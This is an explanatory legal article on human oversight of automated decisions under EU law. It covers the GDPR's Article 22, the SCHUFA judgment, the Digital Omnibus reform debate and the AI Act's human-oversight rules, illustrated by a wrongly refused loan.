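# Human-in-the-Loop and Human-in-Command Oversight of Automated Decisions under EU Fundamental Rights Law

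## What do "human in the loop" and "human in command" mean?

Banks, welfare offices, employers and border authorities use software to make, or help make, decisions about individual people, such as who gets a loan, whose benefit stops and which visa application gets a closer look. European Union law often addresses the risks of this by requiring a person to take part in the decision, review it afterwards or supervise the system. A person who takes part in each decision is a "human in the loop". "Human in command" is a newer and broader idea from EU policy debate. It means that people decide whether, when and how to use such a system, and keep the power to overrule or withdraw it.

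Supporters of both ideas want to protect fundamental rights, above all those in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has the same legal value as the EU treaties. Whether human involvement protects these rights is disputed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, called many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems overly optimistic. Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law forum, warned that human involvement in EU technology law often risks providing "the appearance of oversight rather than its substance".

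### One refused loan, three arrangements

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan. Software compares her records with those of past borrowers and gives her a score of 41 out of 100. The bank lends to people who score 50 or more, so it refuses her. But the score is wrong, because her file contains an unpaid debt that belongs to somebody else with the same name.

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software, with or without machine learning, to make or largely determine a decision about a person. For example, a bank may use software to score loan applications. If nobody at the bank has a real influence on a refusal, the decision is solely automated, which triggers Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If the software only passes the score to a loan officer who formally decides, the bank is using decision support. In practice the distinction is blurred, because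 an officer can formally decide every case while always following the score.

The usual EU definitions of the three arrangements come from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in June 2018. The group's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the Commission published in April 2019, lists seven requirements for AI systems. One is human agency and oversight, and the group named three ways to achieve it.

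Human *in the loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The woman's refusal would then go to a loan officer before it became final. She gets her loan if the officer reads the file, calls her and learns that she never had the debt, but probably not if he has two hundred files to clear before five o'clock. The expert group thought intervention in every cycle was "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases.

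With a human *on the loop*, people can intervene during the system's design and monitor it while it runs. The system sends the refusal automatically. An employee watches the totals on a screen and can stop the system or reverse a result. If refusals double the week after the bank changes its data supplier, she may well notice. But one wrong debt in one file won't show up in the totals, so the applicant has to complain and hope the bank corrects it.

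A human *in command* oversees the activity of the system as a whole, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it. The expert group included the powers to not use the system in a given situation, to set how much discretion staff keep, and to ensure that someone can override a decision. In the bank, these powers belong to management, which could have ruled that software may approve loans but never refuse them, or that no debt counts until the applicant has confirmed it. Either rule could have prevented the woman's loan from being refused, even if the managers who made it never saw her file.

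*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the metaphor's imprecise border between "in" and "on" the loop with a causal test of whether the process would produce a decision without the person's contribution. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a "gate". If the system produces decisions by default and the person can only prevent or change them, she is on the loop and works as a "switch". Suppose the bank gives its loan officer 24 hours to object and then posts the refusal automatically. He is on the loop, because the refusal goes out if he does nothing. A colleague who reviews the same file but has to sign the refusal before it goes out is in the loop.

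The test also shows how little being "in the loop" requires. An officer who clicks "approve" on every file satisfies the definition, but as Baum and Laux point out, that does not make him an overseer. Other writers use the phrase more broadly. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research that has studied credit decisions, count the people who clean a system's training data as humans in the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises force; and machine learning, where the person's corrections are used for further training. A legislator who calls for "a human in the loop" could mean any of these people.

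According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve each decision gives the strongest but slowest control and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. The same work describes a third position, "over the loop", in which people set a system's objectives and review its aggregate performance. This is close to human in command and works at any volume, but the people overseeing the system see individual harm late. The work suggests layering all three, with approval of single decisions kept for high-value decisions and those affecting vulnerable people.

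How late a human in command would notice the harm depends on the definition used. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary on the portal In Principle, contrasts the three models and assumes that people in command never look at individual cases. In its example of a system that sets employees' pay rises, the overseers would check that the results stay within a defined level of parity, but would not analyse any one person's rise. The expert group's definition is broader, since it includes the ability to override a decision. The difference is large for the woman with the wrong debt. Under the narrower definition, her bank could be in full command of its scoring system, with error rates well within the target, even though its decision about her was wrong.

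### Where "human in command" came from

The term "human in command" entered EU policy through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil-society groups. On 31 May 2017 the Committee adopted *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion on its own initiative. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch lawyer from the Workers' Group, drafted and defended the opinion as its rapporteur. She called for an approach in which "machines remain machines" and people always keep control over them.

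Muller used "human in command" to mean more than being able to switch AI off. In the EESC's press release on the opinion, she said people should decide "if, when and how" AI is used in everyday life, including how transparent it is and whether it should perform certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions. In this sense, citizens and their legislators are in command of how a technology spreads. The opinion accordingly called for European standards, which Muller compared with those for food and household appliances.

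A year later she proposed something closer to a legal rule. As Solal (2018), in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, reported for the news service Agence Europe, Muller wanted the degree of risk to determine who decides. Where the risk is high, a person should decide, possibly with a machine's help. Elsewhere a machine may decide, provided that a human being can explain its "reasons". She described this second rule as having a human "in command". A bank that uses a simple points table could meet it by showing which entry lost the applicant nine points, but a bank that uses a large neural network may have no comparable explanation, in which case it could not let the network decide.

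Labour lawyers took up the phrase "human in command" early. In *Negotiating the Algorithm*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization, De Stefano (2018) tied it to collective bargaining. Employers already have authority over workers, and management software extends that authority. De Stefano therefore wanted unions and works councils to help govern such systems, so that command would not rest with the employer alone. The expert group's definition describes what the people in command can do but does not specify who they are.

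In its January 2019 position paper, the EESC repeated the 2017 formula and opposed legal personality for robots or AI, arguing that it would undermine the preventive effect of liability law. If a machine could owe damages, the people behind it would have less reason to be careful. Three months later the expert group, of which Muller was a member, put "human-in-command" into its guidelines. This turned a claim about society's choices into one of three oversight designs for an organisation that runs a system.

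Later texts kept parts of the content but used different terms. In *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), its response to the guidelines, the Committee spoke of control and oversight. It insisted that people "retain the freedom to decide differently from the AI system", that employers consult workers before introducing systems that monitor or evaluate them, and that workers learn how to stop a machine in an emergency. It also doubted that oversight alone would show who is responsible when something goes wrong, and asked for rules that assign responsibility to a natural or legal person.

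The European social partners (2020), the EU-level federations of employers and trade unions, chose "human in control" for their framework agreement on digitalisation. They agreed that the control of humans over machines and AI "should be guaranteed in the workplace", but did not define the principle and listed it among "measures to be considered". The chapter on dignity and surveillance is more concrete, providing that where an employer uses AI in recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal, an affected worker can ask for human intervention, contest the decision, or both. The agreement also sets out a joint process for introducing digital technology, which runs from a shared survey of risks through trials to regular monitoring and includes information and facilities for workers' representatives. This process is closer to Muller's "if, when and how" than the control principle is, because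 it begins before the system is in use.

The Committee returned to its own phrase, "human in command", in September 2021, when it adopted its opinion on the draft AI Act by 225 votes to 3. In *KI-Verordnung* (2021), the German text of that opinion, it used the human-in-command approach as the basis for demanding that the Act reserve certain decisions for people. These were decisions with a moral dimension and legal or social consequences in the justice system, law enforcement, social services, health care, housing, financial services, labour relations and education. Muller, again the rapporteur, explained in the EESC's release *AI in Europe* that "not all decisions can be reduced to ones and zeros".

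This is hard to reconcile with her 2018 position, which allowed a machine to decide as long as humans were "in command". By 2021, the same principle was used to argue that in some fields a machine may not decide at all. Financial services is one of those fields, so the 2021 version would probably require a human to make the decision to refuse the woman's loan, while the 2018 version might only require that the bank can explain her 41 points.

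In its 2021 opinion, the Committee also wanted the ban on social scoring to cover private organisations. It distinguished scoring from legitimate assessment by its use of information that is not reasonably relevant or proportionate to the purpose. A bank could then weigh her repayment record but presumably not her circle of friends. The Committee also noted that the person overseeing a system is usually an employee, and wrote that workers who disregard a system's output should have no reason to fear demotion or dismissal for it.

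### What the term is worth in law

Few legal works explicitly compare "in the loop" with "in command". Apart from In Principle, the clearest comparison is in Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), who discuss all three arrangements and propose choosing among them by risk, but they write more about AI ethics than law. Several authors reach similar conclusions without using the phrase "in command". In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) argues that this right has failed in each of its purposes, and that the law should foster human agency by means other than putting a human in the loop. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous, rigorous assessment of whether human control works, which no single reviewer could carry out from one file.

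In Baum and Laux's taxonomy, "anticipatory involvement" comes closest to human command. People set limits on a live system in advance, inspect how it behaves and revise the limits. The overseer judges whether "the space of permissible decisions" is adequately constrained, whereas a reviewer judges whether a particular decision was acceptable. The taxonomy covers only systems in operation, so it leaves out the choice whether to have the system at all, which is the "if" in Muller's formula.

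The term "human in command" has no legal force of its own. The Committee's opinions are advisory, and the expert group's guidelines are voluntary. The social partners' agreement rests on Article 155 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allowed them to ask for a binding Council decision. They instead left implementation to their own members, who had three years to carry it out under national practice. The AI Act comes closest to giving the term legal force. As In Principle notes, its recitals 7 and 27 refer to the expert group's guidelines and to systems that humans can appropriately control and oversee. But recitals explain a law and create no duties, and the phrase "human in command" does not appear anywhere in the Act, whose operative rule, Article 14, is about "human oversight".

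So the woman cannot sue her bank for failing to have a human in command. Some of what the phrase covers may bind the bank under another name, but other parts are only proposals. Anyone who relies on the idea in a legal argument has to say which parts are legally binding.

### The Charter rights at stake

The rights that oversight is meant to protect do have legal force. Six of them come up repeatedly in disputes over automated decisions.

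| Charter right | What it secures | How a score can injure it |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity (Article 1) | Respect for each person as a person | A welfare office stops a disabled man's allowance because people with similar records have often cheated, and nobody there has considered him or can answer him |
| Private life (Article 7) | Private and family life, home, communications | An agency joins tax, housing and benefit records to infer whom a claimant lives with |
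| Data protection (Article 8) | Fair processing on a legal basis, with access and correction | A namesake's debt lowers an applicant's score, and she can neither see the entry nor correct it |
| Non-discrimination (Article 21) | No discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age | A model trained on past lending marks down everyone from a district where mostly one ethnic minority lives |
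| Good administration (Article 41) | A hearing before an adverse decision, access to the file, reasons | An authority refuses an application without hearing the applicant and gives a number as its only reason |
| Effective remedy (Article 47) | A fair hearing before an independent court | A judge cannot test a refusal because the software's vendor keeps the workings of the score secret |

Harms of this kind have occurred with two systems that Ljungholm (2026) treats as landmarks. The Dutch government's SyRI linked records from different public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud, until a court in The Hague struck down its legal basis in 2020. The British Home Office sorted visa applicants by risk with a tool that used nationality as a factor, and withdrew it after a legal challenge, also in 2020. Neither case produced a ruling under the Charter (the Dutch court applied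 the European Convention on Human Rights), but the harms are those that Articles 7 and 21 of the Charter protect against.

Hofmann and Pflücke (2024) separate substantive rights, such as non-discrimination, from procedural ones, such as good administration and effective remedies. The procedural rights depend heavily on the decision-maker giving reasons. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), writing about public authorities, argue that any kind of human review requires detailed reasoning about the information and data behind a decision, and that such reasoning also helps secure an effective remedy. A reviewer who sees only "41" can assess the decision no better than the applicant can. Muller's demand that somebody be able to explain the machine's reasons therefore has a counterpart in established principles of public law, at least where the decision-maker is a public body.

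Under Article 51, the Charter applies to the EU's institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. The text of Article 41 covers only the EU's own institutions and bodies, but national authorities owe comparable duties under general principles of EU law. Charter rights apply to a private bank mostly through legislation such as the GDPR and the equality directives.

Most of the rights can also be limited under the conditions in Article 52(1). For example, a welfare agency that scores all its claimants for fraud risk to choose whom to investigate interferes with private life and data protection, so the scoring needs a basis in law. Galetta and Hofmann argue that this law must specify in advance, in some detail, what the system can do. The interference must also respect the essence of the right, the core that no public interest can outweigh. A law that barred every court from examining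 the agency's decisions would fail this condition, because nothing would remain of the right in Article 47. Finally, the scoring must either protect the rights of others or pursue an objective of general interest that the EU recognises, such as preventing fraud on public funds.

The remaining requirement is proportionality, which lawyers usually divide into three questions. The first is whether the measure is suitable, meaning that it helps to reach the objective. The agency's score is unsuitable if it finds fraud no better than a random draw. The second is whether the measure is necessary. It is not if a less intrusive method, such as a score built from half as many records, would work as well. The third is whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected, which depends partly on how many honest claimants the agency investigates, what happens to their payments during the investigation,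 and what safeguards they have.

Dignity stands apart. Under Article 1 it is inviolable, so an agency cannot trade it against savings, however large.

A human in the loop is relevant mainly to the last question in this test, as a safeguard for the claimant whose file she opens. Suitability and necessity are harder for her to judge. She sees only the files the system has selected, so however many she reads, she cannot tell whether the score works better than random selection. Someone must commission that comparison and have the power to switch the system off if the results are poor.

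## When does data protection law guarantee a human decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR is the closest EU law comes to a right to a human decision-maker. It binds banks, employers and most public authorities, while police and prosecutors follow a similar rule in the Law Enforcement Directive. Both rules cover only decisions that are fully automated, so an organisation can avoid them by giving a person real influence over the outcome. Many disputes are about whether a person who had a role in the procedure had any such influence.

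### How Article 22 works

Article 22(1) gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping somebody's housing benefit has a legal effect. Automatically refusing an online credit application, an example from recital 71 of the regulation, may not change the applicant's legal position but still affects her significantly. Choosing which shoe advertisement somebody sees usually has neither kind of effect.

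In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 contains a prohibition in principle, which an organisation infringes whether or not anyone complains. There had been a long disagreement over whether the word "right" in the article meant that people had to invoke it. The Court rejected that reading, under which a bank could let software refuse ten thousand applicants and would break the law only towards those who objected.

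The prohibition has three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

The scope of the contract exception depends on the word "necessary". The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, interpreted it narrowly in guidelines revised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A bank with loan officers would struggle to meet that standard, though the Working Party accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software for a first sift. The bank would also find it hard to rely on consent, which must be freely given, because an applicant who can get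 a loan only by agreeing to automation has little freedom to refuse.

If a bank relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the applicant at least obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the automation, Article 22(3) does not apply, and the legislator must lay down "suitable measures" instead. Drawing on recital 71, the Court of Justice of the EU held that these measures must include the same three safeguards, as well as sound statistical methods and steps to correct inaccuracies, minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

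Those last duties concern the design of the scoring system, not the review of a single file. Supporters of human command ask for such duties, and here they are already law, although the Court did not use the term.

A solely automated decision may be based on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. Both cases also require suitable safeguards.

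### A person before the decision, or only on request

Article 22 can require human involvement before or after a decision. If no exception applies, the bank needs somebody with real influence over the decision to be involved before it refuses the applicant. If an exception applies, the software may refuse her at once, and a person looks at her file only if she asks.

The later review has two weaknesses. The applicant gets it only if she knows that software made the decision, realises that she can object, and does so. It can also come too late, because Article 12 of the GDPR gives the bank a month to tell her what it has done about her request and allows it to extend this by two more, by which time somebody else may have bought the flat she wanted.

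However, human review after an automated decision may protect applicants better than human involvement beforehand. A reviewer who acts on request handles fewer cases and hears from the applicant, who may be the only person able to explain that an unpaid debt on her file belongs to someone with the same name. A loan officer who has to clear two hundred files in a day has neither advantage. According to the Working Party, a reviewer under Article 22(3) must be able to change the decision and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. An officer who approves each refusal in advance may give the file less attention.

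### The rule for police and prosecutors

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs personal data that authorities process to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Member states implement it through national legislation, and Article 11 requires them to prohibit solely automated decisions that no law authorises.

| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 11 Law Enforcement Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that trigger the rule | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones | *Adverse* legal effects, or significant ones |
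| Exceptions | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent | Authorisation by law only |
| Minimum safeguards in the article | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a way to contest | Human intervention |
| Sensitive data | Only with explicit consent or for substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Allowed with suitable safeguards |
| Profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data | No separate ban | Banned |

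The directive is stricter than the GDPR about who can permit automation, with good reason, since a suspect has no contract with the police and can hardly give free consent. It offers weaker protection once a decision has been made. Recital 38 mentions an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision, but the article itself guarantees only human intervention. The directive's right of access also omits the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR provides for in such cases. A man whom police software has ranked as dangerous could therefore ask for a person to look at the ranking without knowing what to tell that person.

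### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA sells German lenders forecasts of whether people will pay their debts. It groups people with comparable characteristics and predicts that each person will behave as the others in the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

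The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe her no information about the logic of the score. The lender might owe her that information but could not supply it, because SCHUFA had never given it to the lender. The court therefore asked whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

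On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that an automated credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer whose score is too low. In the Court's view, treating the score as mere preparation would let organisations avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

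To decide whether the processing was solely automated, the Court looked at SCHUFA, where software produces the score. It considered the lender's conduct separately, when assessing the effect on the applicant. The lender therefore cannot take the score out of Article 22 merely by having an employee sign each refusal. The employee makes a difference only if her review sometimes leads to loans for applicants with low scores.

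Consider the woman with her namesake's debt again, and suppose that an outside agency has calculated her 41 points.

In the first version, the bank refuses everyone who scores below 50, and a clerk signs the letters. This is almost exactly what happened in SCHUFA. The agency's calculation of the score is an automated decision and is unlawful unless an exception applies. If one does, the woman can have a person look at the score and can point out that the debt is not hers.

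In the second version, the bank weighs the score. A loan officer reads it together with the applicant's payslips and account history, and four in ten applicants who score below 50 get their loans. A low score still hurts her chances badly. It is unclear whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Refusal is much less common than in Wiesbaden, where it followed in "almost all cases", but a court could reasonably say that a factor that causes six in ten applications to fail carries a lot of weight.

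In the third version, the officer bases the decision on income and savings, and uses the score of 41 only to choose which files to read first. Article 22 does not apply, so the woman has no special right to human intervention, though she needs it less because a person has made the decision. She keeps her ordinary rights under the GDPR to see the false entry and have it corrected.

The second version is the worrying one, because she may face a harmful score without any right to have a person review it. The Court does not specify how much reliance counts as strong. At one point it describes a score as playing a "determining role", which sounds more demanding than "draws strongly", but it does not explain whether the two phrases mean the same thing.

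The judgment also leaves unclear who has to provide the human intervention. If the score is the decision, the duty seems to fall on the agency, whose employee can correct the score of 41 but cannot grant a loan. The bank's employee can grant the loan but may know nothing about how the score was calculated. A sensible arrangement would involve both, but the judgment does not provide for one.

The agency also has difficulty choosing an exception. It usually has no contract with the applicant, though Article 22(2)(a) refers to a contract with "a data controller", which might include the bank. National legislation is the more obvious basis. Germany had a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. Any such law must also comply with the GDPR's general principles, and the Court of Justice of the EU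 added that a national parliament may not fix in advance the balance between the interests of agencies and individuals.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

The SCHUFA reasoning fits cases with three parties. When a bank calculates its own score and its officer signs the refusal, the gap that concerned the Wiesbaden court does not arise in the same way, because the bank has all the information. The question is then the older one of whether the officer contributes enough that the decision is no longer solely automated.

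The usual starting point remains the Working Party's guidelines, under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Routinely applying a system's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Organisations should also record in their data protection impact assessments how much people are involved and at what stage. This record helps a court, which would otherwise have only the organisation's later account of what its staff did.

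Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, adopted much the same criteria in its 2020 guide to AI and the GDPR. Under the guide, the reviewer must be competent and authorised to change the decision, and the reviewer's action must be significant, not symbolic. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, went into more detail on working conditions in a text it opened for consultation in March 2025, with questions for organisations grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance. Time pressure or a confusing screen can prevent a reviewer with full formal authority from reviewing a decision properly, and the reviewer usually cannot fix either problem herself. The Dutch approach therefore makes management partly responsible for whether her review is meaningful.

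None of these texts is binding law, and they leave it hard to prove whether an officer is exercising her own judgment. If she agrees with the software in 98 of 100 cases, she may be rubber-stamping, or the software may have been right all 98 times. To tell which, one would have to check what she did in cases where the software was wrong. Regulators may rely on authority, competence and time because these are easier to check, but an officer can have all three and still fail to notice that a debt is wrong.

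Courts have begun to apply the test. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of them, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. The lower court had accepted Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed the decisions in a 2021 ruling, but the appeal court rejected it. The staff worked at an office in Kraków, the drivers had no opportunity to be heard, and the court considered the human contribution little more than a symbolic act.

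In the other two cases, drivers wanted to know how software was used to make decisions about them. The court ordered Ola to give meaningful information about automated decisions that used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" to allocate work. Uber had to provide information on automated decisions about pay and the allocation of rides. No single ride matters much to a driver, but together they make up his income, and the court was willing to treat the effect of the systems that allocate them as significant. Eight months before SCHUFA, the court had already examined the scoring that shapes a driver's working day as well as the more visible decision to dismiss him.

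Enforcement has since become more expensive for companies. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

### The decisions that Article 22 misses

Even on a broad reading of "solely", Article 22 does not cover most decision support. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, showed that the problem goes beyond token reviewers. Article 22 assumes that there is an identifiable decision and that one can establish who made it, but many organisations sort people in several stages, some handled by software and others by staff.

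A bank might automatically approve applicants who score above 70 points, refuse those who score below 30, and send the rest to an officer. Human involvement looks substantial across all applicants, but an applicant with 28 points gets none. Binns and Veale point out this kind of selective automation, and also a problem with the word "significant". The sorting step could refuse any applicant, but for those in the middle band it only passes their file to an officer. It is uncertain whether to judge the step by what it could do to people or by what it did to the person who complains.

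They also point out that an early automated step can rule out outcomes before a person is involved. A recruiter might interview only the top twenty candidates on a software-ranked list of a thousand. She chooses freely among those twenty, but the software alone excluded the candidate ranked 21st. The ranking was arguably itself a solely automated decision about him, and SCHUFA supports that argument. The employer will reply that the recruiter could have read further down the list. That reply is weak if she never does, but the candidate will have trouble finding out whether she does.

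Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, studied the same gap in migration and asylum, where systems mostly assist officials and rarely replace them. She argues that the category of "automated decision" is too crude for these uses and proposes a taxonomy of automated systems that makes it easier to identify which fundamental rights and special legislation apply to each use.

Such distinctions help in cases like the following two, where asking only whether each decision was solely automated would have missed the problem. Germany's asylum office has used software that estimates from a recording which dialect of Arabic an applicant speaks. The official still decides, so Article 22 probably does not apply. But the estimate is used as evidence of where the applicant comes from, and she needs a chance to challenge a wrong estimate, both with the official and in court. With the British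 Home Office's visa tool, the main danger was discrimination by nationality, a pattern that a hearing for one applicant would not have revealed.

It seems better to keep Article 22's prohibition for decisions without real human influence and to attach separate duties, such as notice, reasons and testing, to systems that merely contribute. Extending the prohibition to every decision in which software plays a substantial part would be simpler, but because its exceptions are narrow, this could make a caseworker's use of a benefits calculator unlawful unless a statute or consent covered it. Some of the separate duties already exist, since the GDPR's rules on accuracy, fairness and access apply whether or not a person takes part in the decision. But the right to an explanation of automated decisions, which the Court of Justice developed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025, still depends on Article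 22.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Its draft would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a rule that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. It would also widen the contract exception, so that automation could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

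The first change removes the language of rights from the opening sentence, but its practical effect may be modest. A rule that permits something "only where" certain conditions hold still prohibits it in all other cases, and the Court already reads Article 22 this way. The draft also kept the safeguards in Article 22(3).

The second change would have a greater effect. At present the woman can argue that her bank does not need to leave the decision to software because it has loan officers. Under the Commission's text that argument would fail, and the bank could refuse her automatically and offer review by a person afterwards. This would appeal to lenders, because the present test leaves them unsure whether instant online credit is lawful. But in many cases where a person must now take part before the decision, applicants would have to ask for a person to review it afterwards.

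Civil society groups opposed the redraft. In *The Digital Omnibus*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, described Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. Trade unionists were also concerned about access to evidence. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reported on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Omnibus weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their rights, but the Commission also wanted to let organisations refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. If a company can refuse a driver's request as abusive because he wants the data for a labour dispute, he may never learn that he has an Article 22 claim.

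In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor resisted the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The definition also affects automated decisions, because Article 22 protects people only where the GDPR applies. An agency that could treat its coded records as non-personal might avoid Article 22 without involving any employee in its decisions.

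The member states soon moved away from the Commission's draft. On 20 February 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a first compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), it appeared to drop both the changes to the structure of Article 22 and the new definition of personal data.

Supporters of reform were unhappy with the Council's general direction. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that much of what survived had moved into recitals and regulatory guidance, which are not binding in the way the articles are. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry appeal published the same month, urged the Council to take its time and not to sacrifice competitiveness for speed. Both objected to the package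 as a whole, and industry's interest in automated decisions is easier to infer from the Commission's text than from these appeals.

EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate, document 14756/26, on 21 October 2026. The mandate is 179 pages long (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White lists changes on pseudonymised data, sensitive data and AI training, but none to Article 22. Together with the February deletion, this suggests that the Council wants to keep Article 22 as it is, but a news summary is weak evidence for the wording of one provision in such a long document.

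Parliament has not adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says that the report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier draft. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo notes that the privacy organisation noyb rated 248 of those from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy, so the draft report may still change.

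Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The trilogue, in which Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate a final text, can begin only after that. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in full in December 2026, including the prohibition the Court found in it. A bank that automates its refusals today cannot rely on the wider contract exception that the Commission has proposed.

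## What human oversight does the AI Act require?

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns a decision about one person, whereas the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the system behind the decision, much as older EU laws regulate lifts or medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. If a bank buys scoring software from a supplier, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

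The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. The requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems that affect decisions about people.

### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a product's safety component, that needs an outside assessment under the safety laws in Annex I to the Act. Software that guides a surgical robot is an example. Or its use may appear in Annex III, a list of areas where errors can harm fundamental rights. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, mentions software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, as well as remote biometric identification. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

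The software that gave 41 points to the woman with the namesake's debt is on the list if it counts as AI under the Act, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce an output. A points table that bank staff drew up by hand probably falls outside this definition, although Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to it.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider makes this judgement itself. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap here, because people may rely too heavily even on software meant only to support them. Once a provider has classed its system as exempt, the safeguards in Article 14 no longer apply. The gap is smaller for credit scoring, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. Recital 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),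 which amended the Act, confirms that a provider claiming the exemption must also document its reasons and register the system.

### What the provider must build

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that remain once the system meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality. Providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. For example, a supplier of scoring software should plan for a clerk who signs every refusal without opening the file, since this is surely foreseeable.

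Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a credit-scoring system could hide the score until the loan officer has recorded her own view. It could also instruct the bank to give each officer no more than forty files a day, but that works only if the bank complies.

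Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable the overseer to do.

| Ability | What it could mean for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the software matches debts by name and can confuse two people |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong | She knows that a low score may make her read the rest of the file less carefully |
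| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 41 describes how similar borrowers behaved, and that this applicant may differ |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | She can grant the loan despite the score |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can halt automatic refusals after a faulty data update |

An officer who knew about the name matching might well have called the woman and discovered the mistake. But Article 14 requires the provider to give the officer these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it does not oblige the officer to open the woman's file.

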